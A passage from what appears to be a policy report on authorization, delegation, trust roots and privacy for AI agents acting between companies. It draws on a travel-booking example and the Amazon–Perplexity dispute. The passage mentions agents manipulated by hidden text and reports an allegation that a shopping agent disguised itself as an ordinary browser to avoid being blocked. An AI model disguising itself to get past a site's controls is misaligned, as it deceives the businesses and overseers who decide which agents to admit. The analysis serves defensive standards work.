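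Otsuka and colleagues list further weaknesses, drawn mostly from security literature on agents. An agent that authenticates to an MCP server may gain access to every tool on it. A tool call includes no verifiable reference to the consent or policy that justified it, and each tool may keep its own log, with nothing to connect Mara's request to the calls that followed. The point about access seems overstated as a description of the protocol, because a server can require additional scopes for a sensitive tool, and the July revision clarifies how a client should ask for them. But a server doesn't have to do this, so an airline that protects "search fares" and "buy ticket" with the same scope still complies.

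The MCP revision lets servers describe a tool's inputs precisely, using any keyword from a current version of JSON Schema, a language for describing structured data. The airline can declare that "max_price" must be a positive number, and software can reject anything else. But software can't use that declaration to check whether the number includes the price of the bag. The airline could explain this in prose next to the field, but then the limit depends on how a language model interprets the explanation.

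### When an employer decides

In the ordinary MCP flow, each user approves each application's access to each server. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* calls this "ideal" for consumer applications because it leaves individuals in control of their data. In a large company it means thousands of consent screens, and InfoQ (2026) reports that users complained about repeated prompts. The Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension (EMA) moves the decision to the employer's identity provider, which issues an ID-JAG, the short-lived grant described in the section on delegation, if the administrator's rules allow the connection. Employees log in once, and the administrator can withdraw an agent's access in one place.

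EMA works because an administrator who controls the employee's accounts has already decided which services to trust. Mara is a private customer and has no administrator to decide which airlines her assistant may use.

Even inside companies, the identity provider, the application and the tool's authorisation server must all support EMA, and each is built separately. The Model Context Protocol group that coordinates adoption says EMA is useful only when all three work together, and it collects reports of combinations that don't. If half of the products in each category supported EMA, independently of one another, only one combination in eight would work (0.5³ = 12.5%). Developers also have to add support to their applications explicitly, because the extension is never active by default.

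### Delegation between companies

Two projects aim more directly at a case like Mara's, where the companies share no administrator.

In March 2026, the identity company Vouched donated a framework called MCP-I to the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry body. A month later, the foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) announced the framework's new name, Know Your Agent Operating System (KYA-OS). KYA-OS is a specification, not an operating system. It uses decentralised identifiers, which are names that a party can tie to its own public keys without an account at a central identity provider. Mara's permission would be a verifiable credential that refers to these identifiers and explicitly states its scope.

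KYA-OS has three levels of conformance. Level 1 uses existing login identifiers and tokens, so that companies can start quickly. Level 2 adds full verification of decentralised identifiers, delegation by credential, and revocation. Level 3 adds management of an agent's identity from creation to retirement, and audit records that nobody can change. Having levels makes adoption easier but makes a claim of KYA-OS support less informative. If the broker is at Level 2 and the airline at Level 1, both can claim to support KYA-OS, even though the airline may be unable to check a delegation credential or learn that Mara has withdrawn it.

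The Decentralized Identity Foundation promises verification between organisations without prior coordination. This is plausible for finding a key and verifying a signature, but it can't be true of the decision to believe the issuer, an initial act of trust that Reece thinks no protocol can remove. Otsuka and colleagues add that decentralised identifiers still depend on registries, shared trust rules and revocation lists, which somebody has to coordinate. The Foundation reports demonstrations in which agents bought goods and merchants verified the agent, the buyer and the permission, but it gives no adoption figures for the framework.

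The other project is the Open Delegation & Identity Standard (ODIS), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group that works under the standards body OASIS. ODIS aims to connect the principal an agent represents, the authority the agent has received, and the particular instance that acts. A single OAuth client identifier tends to blur these details. ODIS extends OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE, and builds on SCIM, a standard that lets one company's systems create, update and delete accounts in another's.

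SCIM matters because agents leave accounts behind. Biometric Update reports that the Kantara Initiative's list of risks includes orphaned identities, which remain after an operator retires an agent, and "identity drift", in which an agent's capabilities grow while its level of authorisation stays the same. A way to delete accounts at partner companies would help with orphaned identities. Drift is harder to address because someone first has to notice that the agent has changed.

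ODIS was still a draft on 28 August 2026. It covers identity across enterprise trust domains, so it would suit the broker and the airline better than a private customer.

| Effort | Status | What it specifies | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A 1.0 | Released March 2026 | Agent Cards, which operators may sign; the security schemes an agent accepts; tasks, including requests for more authorisation | Issuing credentials, limits on delegation, the meaning of permissions |
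| MCP | Revised 28 July 2026; authorisation optional | How an application gets a token for one server | The agent's identity, proof of why a tool call was justified, common records |
| EMA | Optional extension to MCP | An administrator's rules in place of each employee's consent | Consumers, and companies with no shared identity provider |
| KYA-OS | In development | Agent identifiers and delegation credentials; revocation from Level 2 | The decision to accept an issuer |
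| ODIS | Draft | An architecture that links principal, authority and instance | Private customers |

China has its own national standard for agent interconnection, with its own identity layer. Two regional profiles would still be far better than a separate system for every company, because one translator could connect them. But a translator can't reconcile the laws behind them. Otsuka and colleagues compared five jurisdictions and found that they disagree about what problem rules on AI identity should solve. China's existing rules, for example, require labels on AI-generated content and the registration of public generative services, but an airline can't use either requirement to determine whether an agent may buy a ticket.

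### The missing vocabulary

None of the efforts in the table defines "book travel", and attenuation depends on such definitions. Software can easily check that €550 is below €600, but it can't determine whether the broker's "trips:purchase" is narrower than the assistant's "travel.book" unless somebody has defined both. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that services can't make this comparison mechanically at present.

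Some existing mechanisms help carry the terms. *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, on the Japanese technology site @IT, lists three that NIST has recommended for finer control. Rich Authorization Requests let an application ask for structured terms, with separate fields for an amount or a payee, instead of a one-word scope. Transaction Tokens carry the context of an authorisation along a chain of calls, and AuthZEN gives applications a standard way to consult a separate policy system. With all three in place, the airline would receive Mara's ceiling intact but would still need a definition of what the ceiling covers.

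Such definitions are probably easier to write for one trade at a time than for agents in general. AP2's constraints are a start for shopping. A spending limit that specifies its currency, includes taxes and extras, and applies to the total would be useful in most shops. Defining "book travel" would require airlines, hotels and brokers to agree on much more, including what an agent may do when an airline cancels a flight.

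Otsuka and colleagues treat the vocabulary problem as part of a wider failure. They reviewed about 80 academic papers, standards, regulations and industry reports, and rated how well ten documents or groups of documents meet the needs of agents. They rated only workload identity, meaning SPIFFE and the work of the WIMSE group, as "available". OAuth, A2A, MCP and the AIMS draft were "partial". SAML, an older standard for logging in through a web browser, failed because it assumes a human at the browser. These ratings are the judgement of three researchers, not the results of tests, but they match the table above in showing authentication as the most mature part and delegation through several agents as the least.

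Their report ends by listing five gaps. Nobody can verify an agent's intent. No production system can prove who authorised an action after several handovers. Many copies of an agent can use the same credential. Organisations set rules for agents they can't observe. Nobody knows what it would cost to verify everything across large fleets of agents.

The report claims that engineering alone will not close any of these gaps. This is convincing for intent, since a valid signature looks the same whether or not hidden text has manipulated the agent. It is less convincing for delegation, because formats such as Biscuit are already available. The remaining work is mostly agreeing on terms and getting companies to adopt them, which is slow and political but not an unsolved research problem.

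### NIST's questions and tenets

NIST has approached the subject through requirements. In a February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked for comments on identification, authentication, authorisation, auditing and prompt injection. Many of their questions were basic, such as what information an agent's identity needs to contain, whether that identity should stay fixed or change with each task, and how an organisation can give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. A less obvious question was whether a user who may see each of several sets of data may also see the result when an agent combines them.

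The paper proposed building on six existing standards: MCP, OAuth, OpenID Connect, SPIFFE, SCIM and Next Generation Access Control (NGAC). NGAC represents an organisation's access rules as a graph of users, objects and their attributes, and can update the rules in response to events. Booth and colleagues considered it suitable for agents because it supports delegation and least privilege. NGAC gives a company a way to write rules, but two companies that use it may still define "travel" differently.

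On 27 October 2026, NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), which sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's summary, every agent should have an identity distinct from the people and systems it works for, and an investigator should be able to trace the agent to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should become involved as the stakes rise. Organisations should also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. This separation corresponds to the fixed policy described in the previous section.

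NIST intends the tenets to work together. To stop a confused deputy, for instance, an organisation needs proper delegation, least privilege, a policy separate from the model, and access decisions that are always the same for the same request. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet every tenet, and the project aims to close the gap through demonstrations in company and consumer settings. NIST will then publish a practice guide with example systems built from commercial products.

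The tenets alone won't make companies' systems interoperable, because they describe the properties of a good system rather than the messages it sends. The broker and the airline could each satisfy all ten and still be unable to read each other's credentials. It therefore matters a great deal whether the example systems come from different suppliers and have to work together.

### What is known about adoption

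Most figures on adoption come from companies' answers to surveys. Otsuka and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Gravitee, a company that sells software for managing connections between programs:

| Finding | Figure |
|---|---|
| Organisations that treat agents as independent identities | 21.9% |
| Organisations that run agents on shared API keys | 45.6% |
| Organisations with full visibility of communication between agents | 24.4% |
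| Average share of deployed agents that organisations monitor or secure | 47.1% |

The first two figures are consistent with NIST's impression that many organisations still rely on borrowed or shared credentials. If nearly half of organisations use shared keys, many services can't tell which agent has called them, let alone verify its delegation chain. However, the survey relies on self-reports, and Gravitee benefits if customers worry about the results. Otsuka and colleagues contrast the 47.1% with organisations' 82% confidence in their ability to govern agents, and call the difference a near-twofold gap. But the 47.1% is a share of agents and the 82% measures an attitude, so their ratio has no clear meaning.

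A different analysis in the same report examined 27 million non-human identities in companies and found 144 for every human identity. This count includes ordinary scripts and services, so it shows how many machine credentials companies already have to manage but little about agents specifically.

For particular standards, the evidence is mainly named adopters. When EMA became a stable extension in June 2026, it had one identity provider (Okta), two applications (Claude and VS Code) and seven services, or 14 possible combinations. The Model Context Protocol project published praise from engineers at Figma and Linear, along with a request for more companies to add support. The payments company Block runs SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth together in production, according to Otsuka and colleagues, which shows that a large firm can operate this combination.

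Better evidence would come from checking many public Agent Cards for valid signatures and testing many MCP servers to see which let callers use their tools without a token. Counting companies that "support" A2A or MCP is a poor substitute, because a company can support A2A without signing its card and MCP without checking callers. The test results would have to be judged by what each server does, since open access is fine for looking up the weather but a serious problem for buying tickets on a stored card.

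### Standardise now or wait?

Waiting creates problems because companies are connecting agents anyway. Otsuka and colleagues find that commercial products already use incompatible credential formats, trust roots and rules for delegation. These differences become harder to remove with each new customer. NIST also argues that some essential parts are ready, such as narrowly scoped tokens that work at only one service, though the standards need further development for agents.

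MCP's history shows the risk of fixing details too early. Its maintainers overhauled authorisation in June 2025. In July 2026 they removed sessions, which had made servers hard to run at scale, and began to phase out the older method of registering clients. A law or procurement rule based on the 2025 design would have kept both sessions and the older registration method. Engineers still disagree about whether a client identifier should name software or an instance, and NIST was asking in February what an agent's identity should contain, so a rule that settled either question now would be partly a guess.

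Researchers and standards bodies also disagree about whether to extend existing standards. Otsuka and colleagues want identity systems for agents to be designed from first principles, because operators can copy agents and the same agent can respond differently to the same input. Kantara's decision to write a separate risk framework for agents gives this view some support. NIST and the ODIS contributors prefer to build on the systems companies already run.

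The differences between people and agents mostly affect what the airline can infer from a credential about an agent's future behaviour. They don't change how to compare €550 with €600, bind a token to one airline or check whether Mara has withdrawn her permission. Extending existing standards looks like the better choice for these tasks, and there is little reason to wait. The meaning of an agent's identity should stay easier to revise.

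MCP now has a reasonable way to combine stability with change. Its maintainers must wait at least 12 months after deprecating a feature before removing it, which gives companies time to adapt, while extensions such as EMA can change on their own schedule. Its weakness is that much remains optional, so a company can adopt the standard early, advertise that it has done so and leave out the authorisation checks. MCP could require authorisation on every server that can spend money or disclose personal data without first settling what an agent is.

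## Who vouches for agents

A common format would let the airline read any company's credentials, but the airline would still have to decide whose to believe. Every credential carries a signature, and somebody has to vouch for the key behind that signature. The airline's software follows the signatures back until it reaches a party on a list that the airline approved in advance. Security engineers call such a party a trust root. Web browsers work the same way. Their makers supply a list of certificate authorities, organisations that vouch for the link between a website and its key.

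Write *R* for the set of keys on the airline's list. The airline can accept a key *k* if it finds a chain of keys

*k*₀, *k*₁, …, *kₙ* = *k*, with *k*₀ in *R*,

in which the holder of each key has signed a statement vouching for the next. Each statement except the last must also give the next holder the right to vouch for others. Otherwise, any customer of a trusted issuer could set up as an issuer.

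No signature can justify adding a key to *R*, so if two airlines have different lists, one can accept a credential that the other rejects without either making a mistake.

### An issuer the airline has never heard of

Suppose the broker's agent identifies itself with a credential from TravelSeal, a small company that vouches for travel agents' software. The airline's agent proceeds as follows.

1. It downloads TravelSeal's public key from TravelSeal's website and verifies the credential. The signature is valid.
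2. It looks for TravelSeal on its list and doesn't find it.
3. It looks for another issuer that vouches for TravelSeal, and finds a statement from an association of travel agents. The association isn't on the list either, and nobody else vouches for its key.
4. The chain has ended without reaching a trust root, so the agent can't accept the credential.

Mara's grant specifies her assistant's key, and the assistant's grant specifies the key of the broker's agent. If the airline trusts the identity service that vouches for Mara, it can still confirm that whoever holds the second key may buy her a ticket for up to €550. It can't confirm that the key belongs to a real brokerage, so it doesn't know whom to pursue over a fraudulent purchase. If it has never heard of Mara's identity service either, it has no grounds for charging her at all.

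The airline could refuse, or let the agent search fares without buying. It could accept payment through a card network it already trusts, which would serve as the trust root instead. Or an employee could investigate TravelSeal and add it to the list, but that might take days, and the broker's authority expires at 15:45.

A longer list admits more honest strangers, but every issuer on it can also vouch for a fraud. Say that the airline trusts 50 issuers, that each can vouch for any agent, and that attackers have a 1% chance of compromising each one in a given year. If these risks are independent, the chance that at least one issuer fails is

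1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%.

The 1% figure is invented, but the total grows quickly with any realistic figure. The airline can limit the damage by restricting what each issuer may vouch for. It might trust TravelSeal to vouch only for travel brokers, and only for purchases under €1,000.

### One registry for every agent

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, propose a design in which the list can have a single entry, a Global Agent Registry. Developers enrol with the registry and declare the most that their software may ever do. When an operator such as the brokerage wants to run an agent, the registry checks the developer's signature, the hash of the code and the operator's login. It also checks that the requested permissions are within the developer's maximum. It then issues an identity card:

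card = Sign(registry's key, agent's identifier ‖ agent's public key ‖ *S*),

where *S* is the largest set of permissions the agent may ever use. With the registry's public key, the airline can verify the card of any agent in the world. TravelSeal becomes unnecessary, because the brokerage's agent either has a card or doesn't.

Zou and colleagues concede that a compromise of the registry "would be catastrophic". They stress that the card ties an agent to its developer, code, operator and setting, and that each link has its own signature, so someone who steals the operator's login can't substitute different code. But their formula contains only the registry's signature, because the registry makes the other checks before it signs. An attacker with the registry's key could skip those checks and issue a card for a brokerage that doesn't exist. The security analysis assumes that nobody has stolen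 this key.

The registry itself relies on a login service, such as Google's or GitHub's, to identify operators, so a hijacked account could be enough to register as somebody else.

The design also fits Mara's booking imperfectly. An agent can issue a narrower card to a sub-agent only if both belong to the same organisation, so Mara's assistant couldn't issue one to the broker's agent. The two agents would have to be registered separately and open a session limited to the permissions they share, and no chain of cards would connect the broker to Mara.

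Zou and colleagues allow for a federated registry or one backed by a distributed ledger. They also expect companies, cloud providers and open communities to run their own registries, which would have to recognise one another. That seems realistic, but it means the airline would again have to decide which registries to trust. The paper is a proposal, and it leaves formal verification, performance measurements and simulated attacks to later work.

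### A provider that applies the users' rules

SAGA, a 2025 design, also relies on a central party, the Provider, but has it enforce rules that users write. Each user's contact policy states which agents may contact that user's agents. Mara might admit only the agents of three brokers she has used before.

Kroehl (2026), in *Trust Without Trusting*, describes SAGA's enforcement as formally analysed and strong within one administrative domain. He objects that it presupposes a party everyone trusts, which companies that distrust one another may not have. Kroehl's company runs a different system, but his objection is sound. A contact policy protects Mara from unwanted agents, but it gives the airline no reason to believe TravelSeal. If the airline and Mara used different Providers, each Provider would have to decide whether to believe the other. A compromised Provider could also let through agents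 that Mara's policy excluded.

### Companies that vouch for their own agents

In a federation, each company's identity provider vouches for that company's users and agents, and the company's partners decide whether to trust that provider. The ID-JAG grants described earlier rely on this trust. No central party can cut the brokerage off from every airline at once.

An attacker who takes over the brokerage's identity provider can impersonate the brokerage's agents at all of its partners. The damage should be limited to this if each partner accepts the provider's statements only about the brokerage's own agents. If the airline's software also accepted its statements about Mara's assistant, the attack would endanger customers who had never used the brokerage.

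Federation puts newcomers at a disadvantage. A small brokerage has to persuade each airline to connect to its identity provider, and a large airline has little reason to do that work for a company that sells ten tickets a week.

### Identifiers that anyone can create

The small brokerage can create its own decentralised identifier without a registry's approval. But a spammer can create a thousand just as easily, so an identifier alone gives the airline no reason to trust its holder. The airline has to rely on what others say about the holder. For example, a tourism regulator might issue a credential stating that the brokerage is licensed, or a bank might confirm that it has a business account.

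The regulator and the bank are then the trust roots. A compromised issuer can vouch for frauds, as a compromised registry can, but only to relying parties that trust it. The main advantage is that the identifier doesn't belong to any issuer. If TravelSeal drops the brokerage, the brokerage can get a credential from another issuer and keep the identifier airlines already know it by.

### Evidence that others can recompute

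Kroehl accepts that whoever runs a marketplace will decide which agents to admit. He wants outsiders to be able to check that the owner has followed its own published rules, without having to trust another inspector. His Combined Evidence Protocol publishes a set of data about the relying parties that use a common set of rules, and records a fingerprint of the data on public ledgers. Anyone who has the data can repeat the calculation, which tests five conditions:

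- 31 days have passed since the thresholds were published, without a valid veto;
- at least 101 relying parties take part, after a filter for fake identities;
- they form at least four independent clusters;
- no single party has more than 10% of the voting weight;
- no cluster has more than 33%.

The clusters defend against someone who invents 101 companies. The software ignores what the parties say about themselves and puts those with nearly the same endorsers into the same cluster. This makes fraud harder, but one of the conditions is redundant. Three clusters capped at 33% each can have at most 99% of the weight, so the cap already requires a fourth.

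A larger problem is that the conditions measure only whether many independent parties have adopted the rules. They don't take admission decisions into account, so the brokerage can't use them to check whether a marketplace wrongly refused it, which is the kind of abuse Kroehl wants to expose. For that, the brokerage would need the separate signed verdict on its request, which his system also produces and others can recompute.

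Recomputation also catches only some kinds of cheating. It lets anyone show that a registry miscalculated from complete data, but if the registry left some relying parties out of its data, everyone who repeats the calculation gets the same wrong answer.

Kroehl reports that the system's verification layer has been live since March 2026, but that one organisation runs the registry, which has only dozens of agents. The five conditions can be run as a demonstration but have no effect across the network yet. In the first phase, the people who check the data must sign data-processing agreements. Opening the checks to anyone will require a later version based on zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a result without disclosing the data behind it.

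| Design | Who admits an agent | Who can exclude it | Who can observe it | If the vouching party is compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One global registry | The registry | The registry, everywhere at once | The registry, when others look up its card | Attackers can create or cancel any agent's identity |
| Provider with contact policies | The Provider, under users' rules | The Provider or the user it wants to contact | The Provider, for the contacts it handles | Users lose the protection of their policies |
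| Federation | Its own company | Its own company, or each partner for itself | Its identity provider and the partners it deals with | Attackers can impersonate that company's agents |
| Self-issued identifiers | Nobody; issuers grant credentials | Each issuer can withdraw its credential, and each relying party can refuse | Relying parties, and issuers that they ask about a credential | Attackers can obtain false credentials from that issuer |
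| Recomputable evidence | The owner of the marketplace | The same owner | The owner, and to some extent whoever has the published data | Others can detect a false calculation but not missing data |

For purchases between companies that have never done business with each other, a mixture of federation and third-party credentials looks safest, because no single theft would undermine every check. But it leaves the most work to each airline. A single registry is easier to use, but a mistake or a grudge at the registry could shut a company out of the whole market.

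### What one company can do alone

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), which the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department, sorts deployments by the minimum shared governance that the interacting agents can rely on.

| Tier | Who sets the rules | In the travel example |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs every agent | The brokerage's search agent hands results to its booking agent |
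| Federated governance | Several organisations agree on rules for a shared environment | Brokers and airlines join a marketplace with an approved list of issuers |
| Open environment | No central authority | The airline receives a credential from TravelSeal |

In the first tier, the brokerage can impose any control it likes on both agents. As agents cross company boundaries, it becomes less able to do so, and control depends more on shared frameworks, public infrastructure and collective action. Reid and colleagues add that each tier brings new kinds of failure. Misaligned incentives appear once several organisations are involved, and in open environments failures can spread through whole populations of agents.

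Even in an open environment, a company acting alone can work out which tier a system belongs to, choose controls to match, and decide not to deploy an agent whose risks it can't control. It can also limit what the agent can do. The airline, for instance, could let unknown agents search fares while selling only to those with a credential from an issuer on its list.

The airline can't create a widely accepted way to identify agents on its own. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards as part of the missing infrastructure that other controls depend on, and assign that gap to researchers and standards bodies. They identify who could act on each risk and note which risks no existing body can handle, but they make no policy recommendations, so they don't settle whether a government, an industry group or a company should run a registry. Their work draws on existing research and consultation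 with practitioners. It focuses on organisations, so it considers consumers' agents like Mara's mainly as part of the environment that organisations face.

### The gatekeeper argument

If governments and standards bodies don't build this infrastructure, companies probably will. Some large companies already filter traffic for many websites and could decide which agents count as verified. The argument that this would shut out small developers depends on four premises.

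1. Most websites can't assess unfamiliar agents, so they will rely on somebody else's list.
2. A few large intermediaries will run the lists that matter.
3. Getting onto those lists will be harder for small developers, and for people who run their own agents, than for large companies.
4. Websites will block or obstruct agents that aren't on a list.

If all four are true, a harmless agent that a student runs on her own laptop may be unable to book a flight, while a large company's agent can. The OpenID Foundation has warned of a two-tier web for this reason.

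The TravelSeal case supports the first premise, because even an airline would struggle to investigate an unknown issuer in time. The second premise is plausible because a list becomes more valuable as more websites and agents use it. Zou and colleagues expect the same effect to hold back their own registry at first, because developers have little reason to join a system that few others use.

Whether the third premise holds depends on the design. Web Bot Auth needs only a web address and a key pair, which a student can obtain cheaply. Enrolling as a developer with a global registry could require much more, and an intermediary might demand a company registration or minimum traffic. Without counts of who applies and who is refused, nobody can tell how large this barrier is.

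There is good evidence that websites will block agents, but the best-known targets, Meta and Perplexity, are not small developers. These cases show that a gatekeeper can exclude an agent, but they don't show that small developers suffer most, even though a student would have less legal help.

Cloudflare's dispute with Perplexity illustrates the second premise. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for a large share of the web, keeps a list of verified bots, and its engineers helped write Web Bot Auth. In August 2025 it removed Perplexity from the list and accused the company of disguising its crawlers as an ordinary browser. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's and had confused requests made for individual users with mass crawling. Whoever was right, Cloudflare's decision alone changed the way many websites treated Perplexity. Those websites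 could set their own rules, but a small shop owner is unlikely to review a list of bots.

Defenders of such filtering reply that websites need protection from abusive traffic. An airline may face agents that reserve hundreds of seats without paying, try stolen passwords or copy its fares every few seconds. Anyone can run many copies of an unidentified agent at almost no cost, so blocking one copy achieves little. An airline that stopped filtering would harm its human customers as well.

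This reply makes a convincing case for checks, but it doesn't show that one company should both run them and decide who passes. A website could verify signatures itself and take lists from several publishers. It could also allow unverified agents a few searches a minute and require payment before holding a seat for them, much as Chan and colleagues would slow down agents without IDs instead of blocking them.

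Kroehl's kind of evidence would help only against a gatekeeper that breaks its own rules. If a rule admits only companies with a million customers, the gatekeeper's decisions could pass every recomputation and still exclude the student.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon argues that the website should decide. After it blocked Meta's Muse in September 2026, its spokesperson said that applications that buy from other businesses should operate openly and respect a business's decision about whether to take part. She compared such applications to food delivery apps and to online travel agencies that deal with airlines (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). On this view, Mara's broker would need the airline's consent as well as Mara's.

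Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, a browser with an agent that can log in to a user's account and place orders. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* dates the lawsuit to November 2025, but Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* dates a warning letter to that month and the lawsuit to March 2026. Amazon accused Perplexity of ignoring requests to stop and of disguising Comet's agent as a normal Chrome browser, so one issue in the dispute is whether a shopping agent must identify itself.

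Perplexity answered that Amazon wanted to keep out agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising. This is probably partly true. Constantin reports that one of Amazon's complaints about Muse is that such agents bypass the personalisation of its shopping pages, which is a commercial objection, not a security one. But Amazon could have commercial reasons for its rule and still be right that a disguised agent is hard to police.

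In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily barred Perplexity's agent from Amazon after finding strong evidence that Perplexity had broken a federal computer-hacking law. According to Engadget, to win under that law Amazon must prove that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

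The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the ban on 4 August. It reasoned that Comet needs a user's direction to shop on Amazon, so the users, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. The Indian Express calls this the first ruling by a federal appeals court on whether agents acting for users may legally access online platforms. The court added that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, and on 10 September the court left the ruling in place.

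The ruling concerned only a temporary ban and one theory of computer hacking. The court based its reasoning on who had accessed the computers, not on whether Comet had identified itself. It refused to ban Perplexity's agent, but it did not give agents a right to shop anywhere or order Amazon to serve them. Amazon needed no injunction to begin blocking Muse ten days after the court's September decision.

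Amazon has since changed its legal approach. Its amended complaint, filed on 21 September, accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Constantin notes that both this complaint and the block on Muse rely on contract law instead of hacking law. Muse's users saw a message citing Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". The appeals court's reasoning may even help Amazon here, because if it is users who access the site, they have also accepted its terms.

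Perplexity asked the court to dismiss the amended suit. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). That would make sense, since an employee who accesses Amazon isn't a customer directing an agent.

The latest decision became public on 1 December. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that the judge removed parts of the amended suit but let Amazon proceed with its claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads. Surviving a motion to dismiss means only that Amazon may try to prove those claims, so whether a shopping agent must identify itself remains undecided.

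## How verification can turn into surveillance

A court could order shopping agents to identify themselves without making them name their users. But Flanagan warns that the information that companies exchange to establish trust in an agent may be enough to identify its user. The checks that protect Mara's money can also record what she was doing.

### Tracing one act and watching everyone

Linkability is the ability to tell that two records concern the same agent or principal, even if neither record contains a name. Suppose a pharmacy and an airline each have a record of an agent identified only as K52. Anyone who sees both records knows that the same customer bought insulin and a ticket to Oslo. If another company's record connects K52 to a customer named Mara, anyone who sees all three records knows that Mara made both purchases.

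Some linking is necessary. If somebody charges Mara for a ticket she never wanted, an investigator has to connect the purchase to an agent, and the agent to whoever controls it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes this ability in a principle called traceable identity. Under that principle, agents have unique identifiers partly so that others can attribute actions to them afterward and intervene if they malfunction or cause harm.

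Tracing starts with a harmful act and looks for the person behind it, while surveillance collects the acts of a particular person, or of everyone, whether or not anyone has been harmed. The same records can serve both purposes. If the airline's log lists the principal for each purchase, an employee can look up who made a particular purchase, or just as easily find every purchase Mara has made. In practice, whether the log is used for tracing or surveillance depends on who holds it and what they have to show before they may search it.

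### Five ways a check leaves a record

The simplest way to link records is through an identifier that an agent uses everywhere. *The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* (Palakodety, 2025) describes numbers such as the US Social Security number as "universal join keys", because anyone with two databases that contain the number can match their rows. The key that Mara's assistant uses to sign requests would work the same way. A product name shared by a million users reveals almost nothing about Mara, but an identifier for her own assistant links everything it does for her. A new identifier for each session would help, but not if the assistant reuses a grant, because two airlines that receive copies of the same signed grant can match the signatures.

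A live check creates a record at the issuer, which has no part in the sale. Mara's identity service never sees the ticket, but after a year of these checks it has a dated list of companies her agents have dealt with.

Delegation chains can spread Mara's name further. South recommends tokens that identify both the user and the agent because they make delegation auditable, but these tokens also reveal the user's identity to every company that reads them. If the broker's agent attaches Mara's chain to its fare searches with twelve airlines, all twelve learn that she wants to go to Oslo, even though she buys from only one.

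The terms of a mandate can also reveal more than the purchase does. Flanagan contrasts a record of visits to several airline websites with an instruction to find a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a set amount and gets the traveller to a job interview her employer doesn't know about. The instruction reveals what she is trying to do and which decisions she will leave to software, and no single party necessarily needs all of that information. Adding an arrival time to Mara's grant would stop her agent from booking a flight that arrives too late for the wedding, but the broker and the airline would also learn something about her day.

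All these records become more dangerous if somebody keeps them. Otsuka and colleagues call for audit trails of delegation that nobody can alter and that persist across company boundaries. They add that the trails should not expose proprietary workflow details, which protects the companies. Mara needs similar protection for her travel plans, because if nobody can remove an entry, her trip to Oslo stays in the log as long as the log exists.

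If her booking left all of these records, the parties could learn the following.

| Party | What it needs to know | What else it could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Company that runs the assistant | Her instructions for this trip | Everything else she asks the assistant to do |
| Identity service | That it issued her credential | Which companies check the credential, and when |
| Broker | The route, the deadline and a price limit | Her name, when she has to arrive, and earlier requests under the same identifier |
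| Airline that sells the ticket | The passenger's name and a valid payment | The most she would have paid, and which assistant she uses |
| Airlines that only quote a fare | The route and date | Her name |
| Card issuer | The amount and the payee | Her agents' purchases at other shops |

An airline has to know who is on its plane, so the seller has to record her name. But the companies could complete the booking without most of the information in the right-hand column.

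### When a check informs the issuer

Web browsers offer a precedent for live checks. Under the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), a browser could ask the authority that had issued a website's certificate whether it was still valid. The authority could then see which website a particular internet address was visiting. Feisty Duck's *The Slow Death of OCSP* adds that these requests were unencrypted, so anyone monitoring traffic to a couple of the main authorities could learn a great deal about who visited what. Browsers could reuse an answer for hours or days, so the authorities saw many visits but not all.

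Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority, turned off its OCSP service in August 2025. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gives privacy as the main reason and running costs as another. The service had handled about 340 billion requests a month at its peak earlier that year. Let's Encrypt deliberately did not keep information from these requests, but Aas points out that it could have kept some by accident or been legally compelled to collect it. Let's Encrypt now publishes lists of revoked certificates instead, which are similar to the status lists described in the section on delegation.

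A more private version of OCSP, called "stapling", had existed for years. The website fetches the authority's signed answer and passes it to the browser, so the visitor's browser never contacts the authority. According to Heise's *Schedule published*, browser makers did not adopt it. A private verification method for agents could also go unused if the companies that have to adopt it gain little from it.

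Live checks on agents could reveal more than OCSP did. A website's visitors all rely on the same certificate, so the certificate authority saw a visitor's internet address but still had to work out whose it was. Mara's credential belongs to her alone, and her identity service already knows her name.

Driving licences on phones have raised the same issue. In June 2025, more than 80 organisations and experts launched the No Phone Home campaign. *Digital Identity Leaders and Privacy Experts Sound the Alarm* (2025), a press release from the American Civil Liberties Union, explains that a government could learn where, when and to whom somebody shows a digital licence, whereas it learns nothing when they show a plastic one. The signatories asked authorities to choose systems without this tracking capability and to put privacy and security ahead of interoperability.

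Their main target was an option in ISO/IEC 18013-5, the international standard for mobile driving licences. AAMVA's *Mobile Driver's License Implementation Guidelines* (2025), from the association of North American motor vehicle authorities, describes two ways for a reader to obtain the data:

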